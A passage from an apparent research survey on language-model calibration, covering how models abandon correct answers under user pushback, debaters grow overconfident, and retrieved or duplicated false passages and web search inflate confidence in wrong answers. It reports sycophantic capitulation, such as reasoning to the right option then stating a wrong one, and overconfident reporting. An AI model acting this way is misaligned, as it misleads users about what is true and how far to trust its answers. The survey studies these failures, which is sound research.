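Here s is 1 if the model gives the right answer in that round and 0 if not, and γ is below 0.5. With γ = 0.4, a model that is right only in the first of eight rounds scores 1, while a model that is wrong only in the first scores 0.67. This weighting suits a setting where the user acts on the first reply. But Li and colleagues analyzed only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score.

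GPT-4o was the only model whose confidence was tracked, and its confidence fell along with its accuracy over the rounds. This is more encouraging than the result of the persuasion experiment, but it does not show that the model was well calibrated. The confidence measure averaged the log-probabilities of five tokens, four of which were the fixed words and punctuation of "The correct answer:". If those four are certain and the answer itself has a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.5^(1/5), or 0.87, which is far too high for an answer with even odds of being chosen.

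Newer models differ widely in how they react to a flat contradiction. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 93 of its 131 right answers when told "You are wrong!" and corrected 11 wrong ones. GPT-5.2 gave up 30 of 133 and also corrected 11, though it gave up more right answers when the user only expressed doubt. Gemini 3 Pro gave up relatively few.

### Debaters who grow surer

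Models that have to defend a position don't give it up, and they become more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each speech the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the debates with each model facing a copy of itself.

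| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, told that the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Copies, ratings visible to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended by rating their own chance at 75% or more, for a total of at least 150%. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Neither side had seen the other's latest speech, and two forecasters with different information can both be optimistic. The averages are stronger evidence of overconfidence. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so calibrated debaters' ratings would average 50% in every round, but the final average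 was 83.3%, 33 points too high.

This argument doesn't require knowing who won, which matters because the AI judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, but that can't explain why the two sides' confidence added up to more than 100%. If both sides had known about this advantage, one would have reported 70% and the other 30%.

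Good arguments from the opponent should have lowered some ratings, but each model rated itself just after writing its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech for that round. The most recent text it had read was therefore the case for its own side. When prompted to consider how the opponent could win, models raised their average confidence only from 67.0 to 70.1 over the debate.

### Why debaters harden and assistants yield

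Debaters' confidence rose by about 11 points whether or not their opponents could see the ratings, so bluffing is unlikely to explain the increase.

User authority explains part of the difference. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome after telling them that either the user or a named third party expected it. The user's opinion moved the estimates further. From a starting probability of 50%, the average extra shift would raise the estimate to 51.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 65% for Llama 3.2 3B and 76% for Llama 3.2 1B. The effect is real but small in the commercial model, and some of it may be justified because a user may know more about the case than a third party does.

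The assigned role probably matters more than whether a user is present, since a debater can't concede. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed causal questions with no user present and were free to change their answers. A model that was persuaded by the other usually became considerably more confident, and a model that defended its answer did not become less confident. Some of that rise may be justified, because agreement with another model is evidence, and discussion corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had initially given with over 90% confidence. Still, the models changed their answers without a user to please, which suggests that they did so because they were free to switch.

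The ratings also measure different things. A debater estimates its chance of winning, and it might expect to win with a position it would rate as false. To compare a debater directly with an assistant, an experiment would need to change only the assigned role and keep the question, the opponent and the type of rating the same.

### Telling a change of mind from giving in

Counting how often a model changes its answers doesn't show why it changed them. *Firm or Fickle?* treats every change as a failure, and the debates don't allow any changes. The persuasion experiment partly avoids this problem by measuring calibration, because a model's confidence in its new answer should match that answer's accuracy whatever the reason for the switch.

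How overconfident a model appears after users object depends on how often those users are right. Suppose that real users who suggest a different answer are right 70% of the time. A model that adopts their answers with 70% confidence is calibrated for those users, but it is overconfident by 70 percentage points in a test where the suggested answer is always wrong.

A better test varies the evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) replied to correct answers with "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?", where X was wrong. They replied to wrong answers with a reference note supporting the correct one, either alone or introduced by "I think". The table gives the average share of answers that changed.

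| Model | Right to wrong, under pressure | Wrong to right, reference note | Wrong to right, same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 8B responds mostly to evidence, while the Llama models change their answers readily with or without it. This comparison is rough because the columns cover different questions. In the last column, the same facts persuaded every model less often when presented as the user's opinion, which suggests that the models aren't simply deferring to the user.

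The pressure in this test included a specific answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14 to 49 percentage points. In Tran's study, asking again corrected almost none of 81 persistent errors, but stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them. Models seem to treat a named answer as strong evidence whether it is right or wrong.

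A rational update should also depend on how certain the model was of its first answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests this with user replies of the form "I think the answer is X". Qwen2.5 switched to the user's answer almost always when it was least certain and about a quarter of the time when it was most certain. The tuned versions of OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama 3.1 switched regardless of certainty, which the study classes as compliance.

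A model can also change its mind for a good reason that the user did not supply, because an objection gives it a chance to think again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, told models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the length of the reply they could write before choosing again. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, the change in accuracy is

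Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

When challenged with replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%. Since 34% of its first answers were wrong and 66% were right, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). Lee attributes the gain to the challenge, but the models had chosen their first answers without any reasoning, so a neutral request to work through the problem might have helped as much. Even with the longer replies, Qwen3 4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

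A model's written reasoning sometimes shows directly that it gave in to pushback. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models over eight turns of pushback. The most common failure among the strong reasoners was to reason correctly to the end, supporting the right option, and then give a wrong option as the final answer.

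## How retrieved passages raise confidence without settling the question

A retrieved passage, like a user's suggestion, puts a possible answer into the text the model reads. In a typical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, software turns the user's question into a search query, ranks the passages in a collection and adds the top few to the model's input. BM25, a standard ranking method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. Contriever, a neural method, compares numerical representations of the query and the passage. Neither score measures whether a passage answers the question or is true, and the model's input usually omits the scores.

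Suppose the question is when a town's library opened, and the right answer is 1912.

| Retrieved text | Example | Proper effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage | "The library opened in 1912" | Raise it |
| Irrelevant passage | A bread recipe | None |
| Related passage without the answer | A life of the library's architect | Little or none |
| Counterfactual passage | "The library opened in 1921" | Lower it, if the model had grounds for 1912 |
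| Conflicting passages | One gives 1912, another 1921 | Lower it, unless one source is clearly better |

Even truthful passages lead to overconfidence if the model treats them as certain to contain the answer, as it might treat Oregon as certain in the Portland example. Suppose the search finds a passage containing the answer for 60% of questions, and the model gets 90% of those questions right but only 30% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 66%, so if it reports 0.9 confidence whenever it has passages to read, it is overconfident by 24 percentage points.

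Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured calibration with retrieval in four small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and two models of similar size trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each model read the top three Wikipedia passages for a question, then stated an answer and its confidence. Every model's expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over four question sets, was above 0.4 with either method of ranking passages, and the highest average was 0.58. ECE was lowest on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions (0.17 to 0.27), and highest on Bamboogle, whose questions need two linked facts (0.57 to 0.76).

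To find out which kinds of passage made models overconfident, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write irrelevant, related and counterfactual passages. They then gave models a gold passage, either alone or with two passages of one of these kinds. The table shows results averaged over the four question sets and the three possible positions of the gold passage.

| Passages | Llama 3.1 8B, ECE / AUROC | DeepSeek-trained Llama 8B, ECE / AUROC |
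|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.09 / 0.68 | 0.11 / 0.65 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.16 / 0.55 | 0.12 / 0.61 |
| Gold and two related | 0.14 / 0.58 | 0.13 / 0.60 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.49 |

### Passages that conflict

Adding counterfactual passages hardly changed the models' average stated confidence, but expected calibration error rose by about 0.4. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, accuracy must have fallen by roughly 40 percentage points.

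The loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because the false passages outnumbered the true one and a model that lacks the answer can't identify the true passage. But confidence should have fallen too. If three passages support three different answers and nothing favors any of them, confidence in each answer should be about a third.

In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. The gold passage gave Rigel VII, and the counterfactual ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. The model noted that the passages conflicted, chose Omicron Persei 8 as the most directly stated answer, and reported 80% confidence.

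Results were worse on the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA, where both counterfactual passages had to support the same wrong answer. AUROC fell to 0.33 for Llama and 0.39 for the DeepSeek-trained model, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. The agreement between the passages probably raised confidence, even though a single model had written both.

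Models also tend to choose between conflicting sources when they could decline to. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's nationality, without saying where either table came from. The right choice among the three options was "Can't be answered". OLMo-2 32B gave that option an average probability of 0.2%, Qwen2.5 7B gave it 2%, Llama 3.1 70B 44% and Qwen2.5 32B 59%. Larger models seem to do better within the Llama family but not within OLMo-2, where all three models stayed below 2%.

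### A false passage on its own

When every retrieved passage is false, the input contains no conflicting evidence. In the NOVA experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.78 when given only counterfactual passages. The model may still have learned the right answer in training, in which case the passages contradict what it learned.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, looked for signs of that disagreement in the scores models give to possible next tokens. They used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages to make them plausible but wrong. Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 9B (built mainly for Arabic) then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, with the correct passage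 and with the misleading one.

The researchers calculated uncertainty at each token from its K highest raw scores, a₁ to a_K:

uncertainty = K / [(a₁ + 1) + (a₂ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

Higher scores count as more evidence, so they lower uncertainty. As expected, uncertainty fell when a correct passage turned mostly wrong answers into mostly right ones. But it also tended to fall, most sharply for Gemma, when a misleading passage did the reverse.

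In one example, Qwen2.5 7B was asked who is president of the United States. Without a passage, its highest first-token score was 30.6, for "Joe". After a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, its highest score was 45.3, for "Ol", the start of "Oliver".

Raw scores are a doubtful measure of evidence. Adding 10 to every score would lower the uncertainty figure without changing any token's probability, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. In this example, the top token's lead over the next one also grew, from 4.8 to 13.2, so the model became more certain by either measure.

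Copying could explain some of this, because Zhou and colleagues compared the least uncertain tokens in each reply, and those may be words taken from the passage. Kook and colleagues traced inflated confidence in search agents to copying, and found the inflation in all twenty combinations of model and test they examined.

Giving up a remembered answer can be reasonable, but it should leave some doubt. If a model is 80% confident in one of two answers, and a passage from a source that is right 90% of the time supports the other, the model should switch. But by the same calculation as for an adviser who disagrees, its confidence in the new answer should be only 0.69. Its uncertainty should therefore rise, not fall as observed.

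### Passages that add nothing

When Liu and colleagues added irrelevant or related passages to a gold passage, average stated confidence rose, although the added passages contained nothing that bore on the answer. Calibration worsened much less than it did with counterfactual passages, with ECE rising by 0.01 to 0.07. For the DeepSeek-trained model, the whole fall in AUROC came from Bamboogle, a small dataset, so that part of the result may be noise.

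The researchers suggest that the sheer amount of text makes models overconfident, but their other results complicate this. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower ECE (0.27 versus 0.54) and a higher AUROC (0.74 versus 0.59) when given only irrelevant passages than when given no passages. These figures come from separate tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, irrelevant text may inflate confidence mainly when the input also contains something that looks like an answer.

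An earlier medical study, *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024), concludes that irrelevant documents do little to raise confidence. The study tested nine open models on 2,206 four-option exam questions and took a model's probability for its chosen option as its confidence. The models answered with no document, with an explanation that contained the answer, or with three documents from unrelated questions. The averages below, in percent, combine the study's accuracy figures with its separate confidence figures for right and wrong answers, for documents placed before the question.

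| Model | No document, confidence / accuracy | Document with the answer, confidence / accuracy | Three irrelevant documents, confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 57 / 52 | 96 / 86 | 85 / 52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61 / 49 | 81 / 89 | 59 / 47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63 / 60 | 81 / 90 | 66 / 46 |
| Meditron 70B | 41 / 36 | 50 / 68 | 44 / 36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40 / 38 | 50 / 73 | 39 / 32 |

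The study's conclusion holds for Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 2 but not for Phi-3.5. Irrelevant documents raised Phi-3.5's confidence by 28 points without improving its accuracy, and its confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.51 to 0.80. Qwen2.5 72B became overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell by 15 points, while its confidence rose by only 3.

The other four models are missing from the table because they answered a third or fewer of the questions correctly even when the document contained the answer. Guessing would have given a quarter. Some of them probably did badly because of the prompt format. The study's confidence figures for a second set of questions, PubMedQA, are unusable because the retrieval columns repeat those for the first set, and many of the entropy values, which measure how evenly probability is spread, are higher than is possible with three answer options.

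### When the added confidence is earned

Retrieval also makes answers more accurate, and confidence should rise with accuracy. In the medical study, a document containing the answer raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for the five models in the table. Confidence rose much less in four of them, leaving them underconfident by 8 to 22 points. Only Phi-3.5 was overconfident when given such a document.

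With good documents, models can nearly solve a task that is otherwise hard for them. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models had to judge how much confidence scientific claims deserve. Online search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. If the search found the documents that the claims came from, the models may have looked up the confidence levels instead of weighing evidence. The result also concerns confidence in the claims, not the models' confidence in their own answers.

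Liu and colleagues found that models were poorly calibrated with real retrieval, but worse without it. With the same prompt, average ECE was 0.54 to 0.68 without passages and 0.42 to 0.55 with them, and it fell for every model with both ranking methods. On StrategyQA, however, error was slightly higher with passages in most cases. The researchers suggest that retrieved text may help a model detect gaps in its knowledge. Higher accuracy could also lower ECE, because a confident answer adds less to the error when it is right.

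The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that retrieval makes models more overconfident overall. The effect depends on what the passages contain, which users of a RAG system often don't see.

### Passages that lack the answer

Searches often return passages on the right subject that don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible and definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to name the country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

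The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so software can apply it without knowing the right answer. The researchers labeled 115 difficult examples by hand and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of the labels. They then used the model to sort 1,452 questions from three sets. On Musique, whose questions need two to four linked facts, the supplied passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

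Adding passages made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is appropriate, since passages often supply the missing answer. But when the passages were insufficient, all the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, Gemma 27B most often. Joren and colleagues suggest that any passage may raise a model's confidence. The abstention figures are consistent with this explanation but don't measure confidence.

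The leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the passages were insufficient, and erred or abstained in the rest. Often a model could answer without the passages, or had an even chance of guessing right on a yes-or-no question. In other cases the passages supplied some of the facts and the model supplied the missing one. For example, one question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages described the game and named Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

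A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would throw away all these right answers. The researchers therefore combine two signals:

score = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × sufficiency

Confidence is the model's own rating of its answer. Sufficiency is 1 if FLAMe, a smaller Google model, classifies the passages as sufficient, and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, learns the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ from past answers. The system abstains when the score is below a threshold, so it can treat two answers with the same confidence differently if the passages are sufficient for only one of them.

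Raising the threshold means answering fewer questions but getting a larger share of them right. Adding the sufficiency signal improved Gemma 27B's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10% over confidence alone at the same share of questions answered, when the model answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. The gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro was over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on Musique, where it got only 18.4% right and the regression gave the sufficiency signal a weight of zero.

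The method can fail in two ways. A false passage that answers the question counts as sufficient, so the signal supports the wrong answer. Passages that contradict each other should count as insufficient, but FLAMe processes them in chunks of 1,600 tokens, and the whole set counts as sufficient if any one chunk does. Two chunks that give different answers, such as 1912 and 1921, may therefore both be labeled sufficient.

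### Copies counted as confirmation

Several passages that agree can also mislead if they come from one source. Suppose a user asks whether a mayor has resigned, and the probability before any search is 0.5. A news report of the resignation is four times as likely to appear if the mayor has resigned as if not, so one report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. A second report, by another journalist who checked independently, would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

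If the second article is a reprint of the first, and the second newspaper would have printed it whether or not it was true, its appearance adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.80. Counting the copy as independent makes confidence 14 percentage points too high. Counting ten copies this way gives odds of more than a million to 1. A reprint does add evidence if the second newspaper checks what it prints. If it always reprints true stories but drops half of the false ones, the odds double to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

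Some retrieval methods are designed to count how many passages repeat an answer. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) treats an answer as confident if it appears in more than five different passages, usually out of 100, so six lightly edited reprints of the same text would be enough.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models make the same mistake. They showed four models reports of 80 false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

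| Reports | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

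If models ignored copies, the rows for copies would match the row for a single report. For Llama 3.2 and phi4, these rows differ greatly, and the note about the common source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so copies could add little.

The forced choice between true and false hid part of the effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only those two answers, the model looks best, since its rise from 64% to 76% acceptance could be due to chance. When it could also answer "Unsure", acceptance rose from 11% after one report to 59% after three copies. The note about the source had too strong an effect. The model had accepted 64% of claims from a single source, but with the note it accepted none, not even true ones about invented people. Metales and colleagues infer that it treats the note as a warning and doesn't count sources.

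Acceptance rates aren't confidence scores, and the models had no prior knowledge of these people. Copies had less effect when the facts were familiar. Phi4 accepted 7% of false claims with no report and 24% with three copies of one.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. The 13 open models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally preferred facts attributed to governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse that preference.

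Copies are common in real news. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only about 28% of the collection and left out many matching articles. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

Removing copied reports before the model reads them helps when software can find the copies. In a simulated stream of news, the share of copied lies that the four models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points when they saw only one report from each group of copies. The share of true claims they accepted also fell, by at most 4.2 points on average.

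This defense fails when articles are heavily reworded. The software matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test, which checks whether a later report adds new names, figures or quotations, caught 91% of phi4's rewrites. It caught only 17% of 63 real pairs of articles that drew on a common source, because journalists who rewrite an agency story usually add their own details.

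## Why searching the web makes agents surer of wrong answers

A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. Every query, result and interim conclusion becomes part of the conversation history, so an early guess can shape later searches, and the passages they return can then seem to support the guess.

### One search, step by step

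*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) used a typical search loop. The agent sends a query to a collection of about 100,000 documents and gets five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview. It can then open a page, search again or answer. After 20 rounds, it has to answer without searching.

Suppose the agent first guesses that the town library from the earlier example, which opened in 1912, opened in 1921. If it puts 1921 in its query, the results will favor pages that mention that year, so finding the year on a page is weaker evidence than it looks. The search returns five pages whether or not any of them gives the opening date. A preview may mention the library and 1921 together because of some other event, and the agent may not open the page to check. The agent may stop because it has found the date or because it has run out of rounds,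 and it should be much less confident in the second case. The loop doesn't require the agent to give a probability at any of these steps, and once it has written "The library opened in 1921", the next step starts from that sentence.

Pagadala and colleagues tested some of these steps with open models. When they put the page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, agents built on Qwen3.5 35B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. These figures are rough because each model had only about 25 questions. In another test, they placed the model's own earlier wrong answer in the conversation. Qwen3.5 repeated it in 10% of final answers and Nemotron in 21%, compared with 2% and 3% when the conversation did not mention it. Nemotron's accuracy did not fall, so the repeated answers seem mostly to have replaced other failures.

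A test without search tools shows more clearly how conversation history and retrieved text combine. The researchers gave Gemma 4 31B passages on the right topic that contained neither the correct answer nor the model's earlier wrong one. With only these passages, Gemma abstained on 383 questions. When the conversation also included its earlier wrong answer, in the form "The answer is …", Gemma repeated that answer on 160 of the 383.

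With the same kind of passages, 81.8% of the answers the four tested models gave repeated the earlier answer when it had been stated flatly, compared with 58.6% when it had been marked as an unsure guess. Passages that contained the correct answer helped more than hedging did. With those passages, an earlier error stated flatly lowered accuracy by at most 2 points for three of the models, but by 16 points for Nemotron. The study recorded answers and abstentions but not stated confidence.

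### The pilot study

Xuan and colleagues did measure stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5 3B answer questions directly, then prompted it to use a tool, then trained it with reinforcement learning to use the tool. The tool was search for factual questions and a code interpreter for math problems, which runs the Python programs the model writes and returns the output. The table gives accuracy, followed by average confidence on the questions the model got wrong in all three settings.

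| Tool and questions | Direct answer | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 15.5% / 0.879 | 34.3% / 0.901 | 43.1% / 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7% / 0.859 | 22.4% / 0.911 | 27.4% / 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 12.2% / 0.968 | 4.4% / 0.915 | 18.2% / 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 15.7% / 0.968 | 5.8% / 0.904 | 19.8% / 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 63.4% / 0.971 | 48.6% / 0.913 | 77.0% / 0.890 |

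Compared with answering directly, trained use of search made the model surer of its wrong answers, while trained use of code made it less sure. The researchers report that both differences are statistically significant.

These figures don't establish Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that search worsens calibration. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 0.155 for direct answers to 0.431 for the trained search agent, so some increase in confidence was justified. The trained agent had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.53 on this set. The paper gives no ECE for direct answers, but if the model's confidence was about 0.88 throughout, the error was about 0.72. The model was extremely overconfident with and without search, but by that estimate search improved its calibration on Natural Questions and hardly changed it on HotpotQA (ECE of about 0.67 before and 0.70 after).

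The code agent was also poorly calibrated after training, with an ECE of 0.69 on both AIME sets, which are hard competition problems, and 0.15 on the easier MATH-500. The two tools changed calibration in opposite directions, but the resulting confidence is no more trustworthy with one than with the other.

The experiment also doesn't show that the tools alone caused that contrast, because the questions and training methods differed too. Confidence in the wrong math answers started at 0.97, so it could barely rise. Much of the increase with search came from training. On Natural Questions, access to search accounts for 0.022 of the increase and training for the other 0.047.

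The "web search" in the pilot appears to have been a search of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, since the trained agent's scores match those from the paper's later tests with that copy. The researchers then ran the trained 3B agent with live web search on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions. Accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 34.8% using the 2018 copy, and ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.21. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the agent's average confidence was about 0.96 with the 2018 copy and 0.97 with the live web, so it was almost as confident when most of its answers were wrong as when most were right.

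### Why a failed search looks like a successful one

Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, so the model gets a sign that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, and the passages usually share words with the question even when they don't answer it. The researchers add that the agent may become more confident because it treats searching itself as due diligence.

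The pilot is consistent with this account but doesn't directly test any part of it. Researchers could do that by hiding the interpreter's error messages and checking whether confidence goes back up, or by having the search tool report "no relevant pages found" and checking whether confidence falls. To test the due-diligence idea, they could let the agent search and then withhold the results.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on one part of this, the lack of any sign of failure. They gave nine models 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, or what the capital of Georgia is, which could mean the country or the US state. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it reduced correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%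 of replies.

Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. When all the retrieved documents gave such a sign, models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When all of them seemed to support some answer, models abstained 16% to 20% of the time. The two groups contained different questions, and some may have been more obviously unanswerable than others. In a more direct test, the researchers added ten documents per question saying that it could not be answered, and abstention rose by only 3.6 points on average. They suggest that the added documents ranked too low in the results or that the other documents outweighed them.

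These results fit the idea that search seldom signals failure. They fit less well with another claim by Xuan and colleagues, that noise in the retrieved text causes the overconfidence. Models abstained on unanswerable questions about as often with a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia (50.1%) as with an up-to-date Wikipedia (50.2%). They abstained less often with live web search (46.5%), perhaps because the web more often contains a page that seems to answer the question, and one such page may do more harm than many useless ones.

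*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate. As a rival explanation, it suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have committed to rather than criticize it. It also cites a survey that links growing context to inflated confidence. Both explanations would apply to code agents too, since they also act over many steps and accumulate text. But confidence in wrong answers fell in the pilot's code agents, so commitment and context length alone can't explain why it rises with web search, unless error messages more than offset their effect in code agents.

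### Current frontier agents

Warnings about overconfident search agents go back at least to OpenAI's BrowseComp, a 2025 test that requires agents to find obscure facts on the web. Xuan and colleagues report that on BrowseComp and one other benchmark, agents with tools had higher calibration error than models without them.

Developers have published little on the question since. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* surveyed reports released with major models after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration metrics in any it lists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a related result for factual questions without search. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

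The closest figures for current agents come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). Sánchez tested models from six companies on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, with three attempts at each. The agents searched a folder, not the web. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The table combines the confidence bands Sánchez reports for two of the models, which he chose as extremes because GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in one band and Claude Fable 5 separated its answers best.

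| Model and folder | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, needed documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, needed documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 88.2% | 80.5% |

Both models lost accuracy when the evidence was harder to find, and their confidence fell by less. Overconfidence grew from about 16 to 19 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and from about 2 to 8 for Fable 5. (The last row leaves out four wrong answers for which Fable 5 gave no number.)

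GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence also seems not to have reflected an obvious warning sign, running out of searches. In 25 attempts with the full folder, it used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had. It was right in 11 of these (44%), compared with 88% of the attempts in which it stopped searching by itself. Yet only 5 of its 123 answers in that condition had a confidence below 90%, so at least 20 of the 25 forced answers had a confidence of 90% or more.

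The true gaps are probably smaller, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the full folder had a confidence of at least 80%, but that share falls to about half under Sánchez's provisional rescoring. He also did not test the models without documents, so the study shows that agents that search are overconfident, but not that searching caused it.

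Some recent models can report sound confidence on other tests. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing when a quarter of the guesses are right and each is given 25% confidence. Testing such models on the same questions with and without search would show whether the pilot's result holds for frontier models, which are far more accurate when they search. Anthropic's mid-2026 model scored 94.2% on DeepSearchQA, a test of search agents, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An agent that was right 94% of the time and always reported 98% confidence would be overconfident by only 4 points, but its confidence would not show which answers were wrong.

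### Search and the certainty of scientific claims

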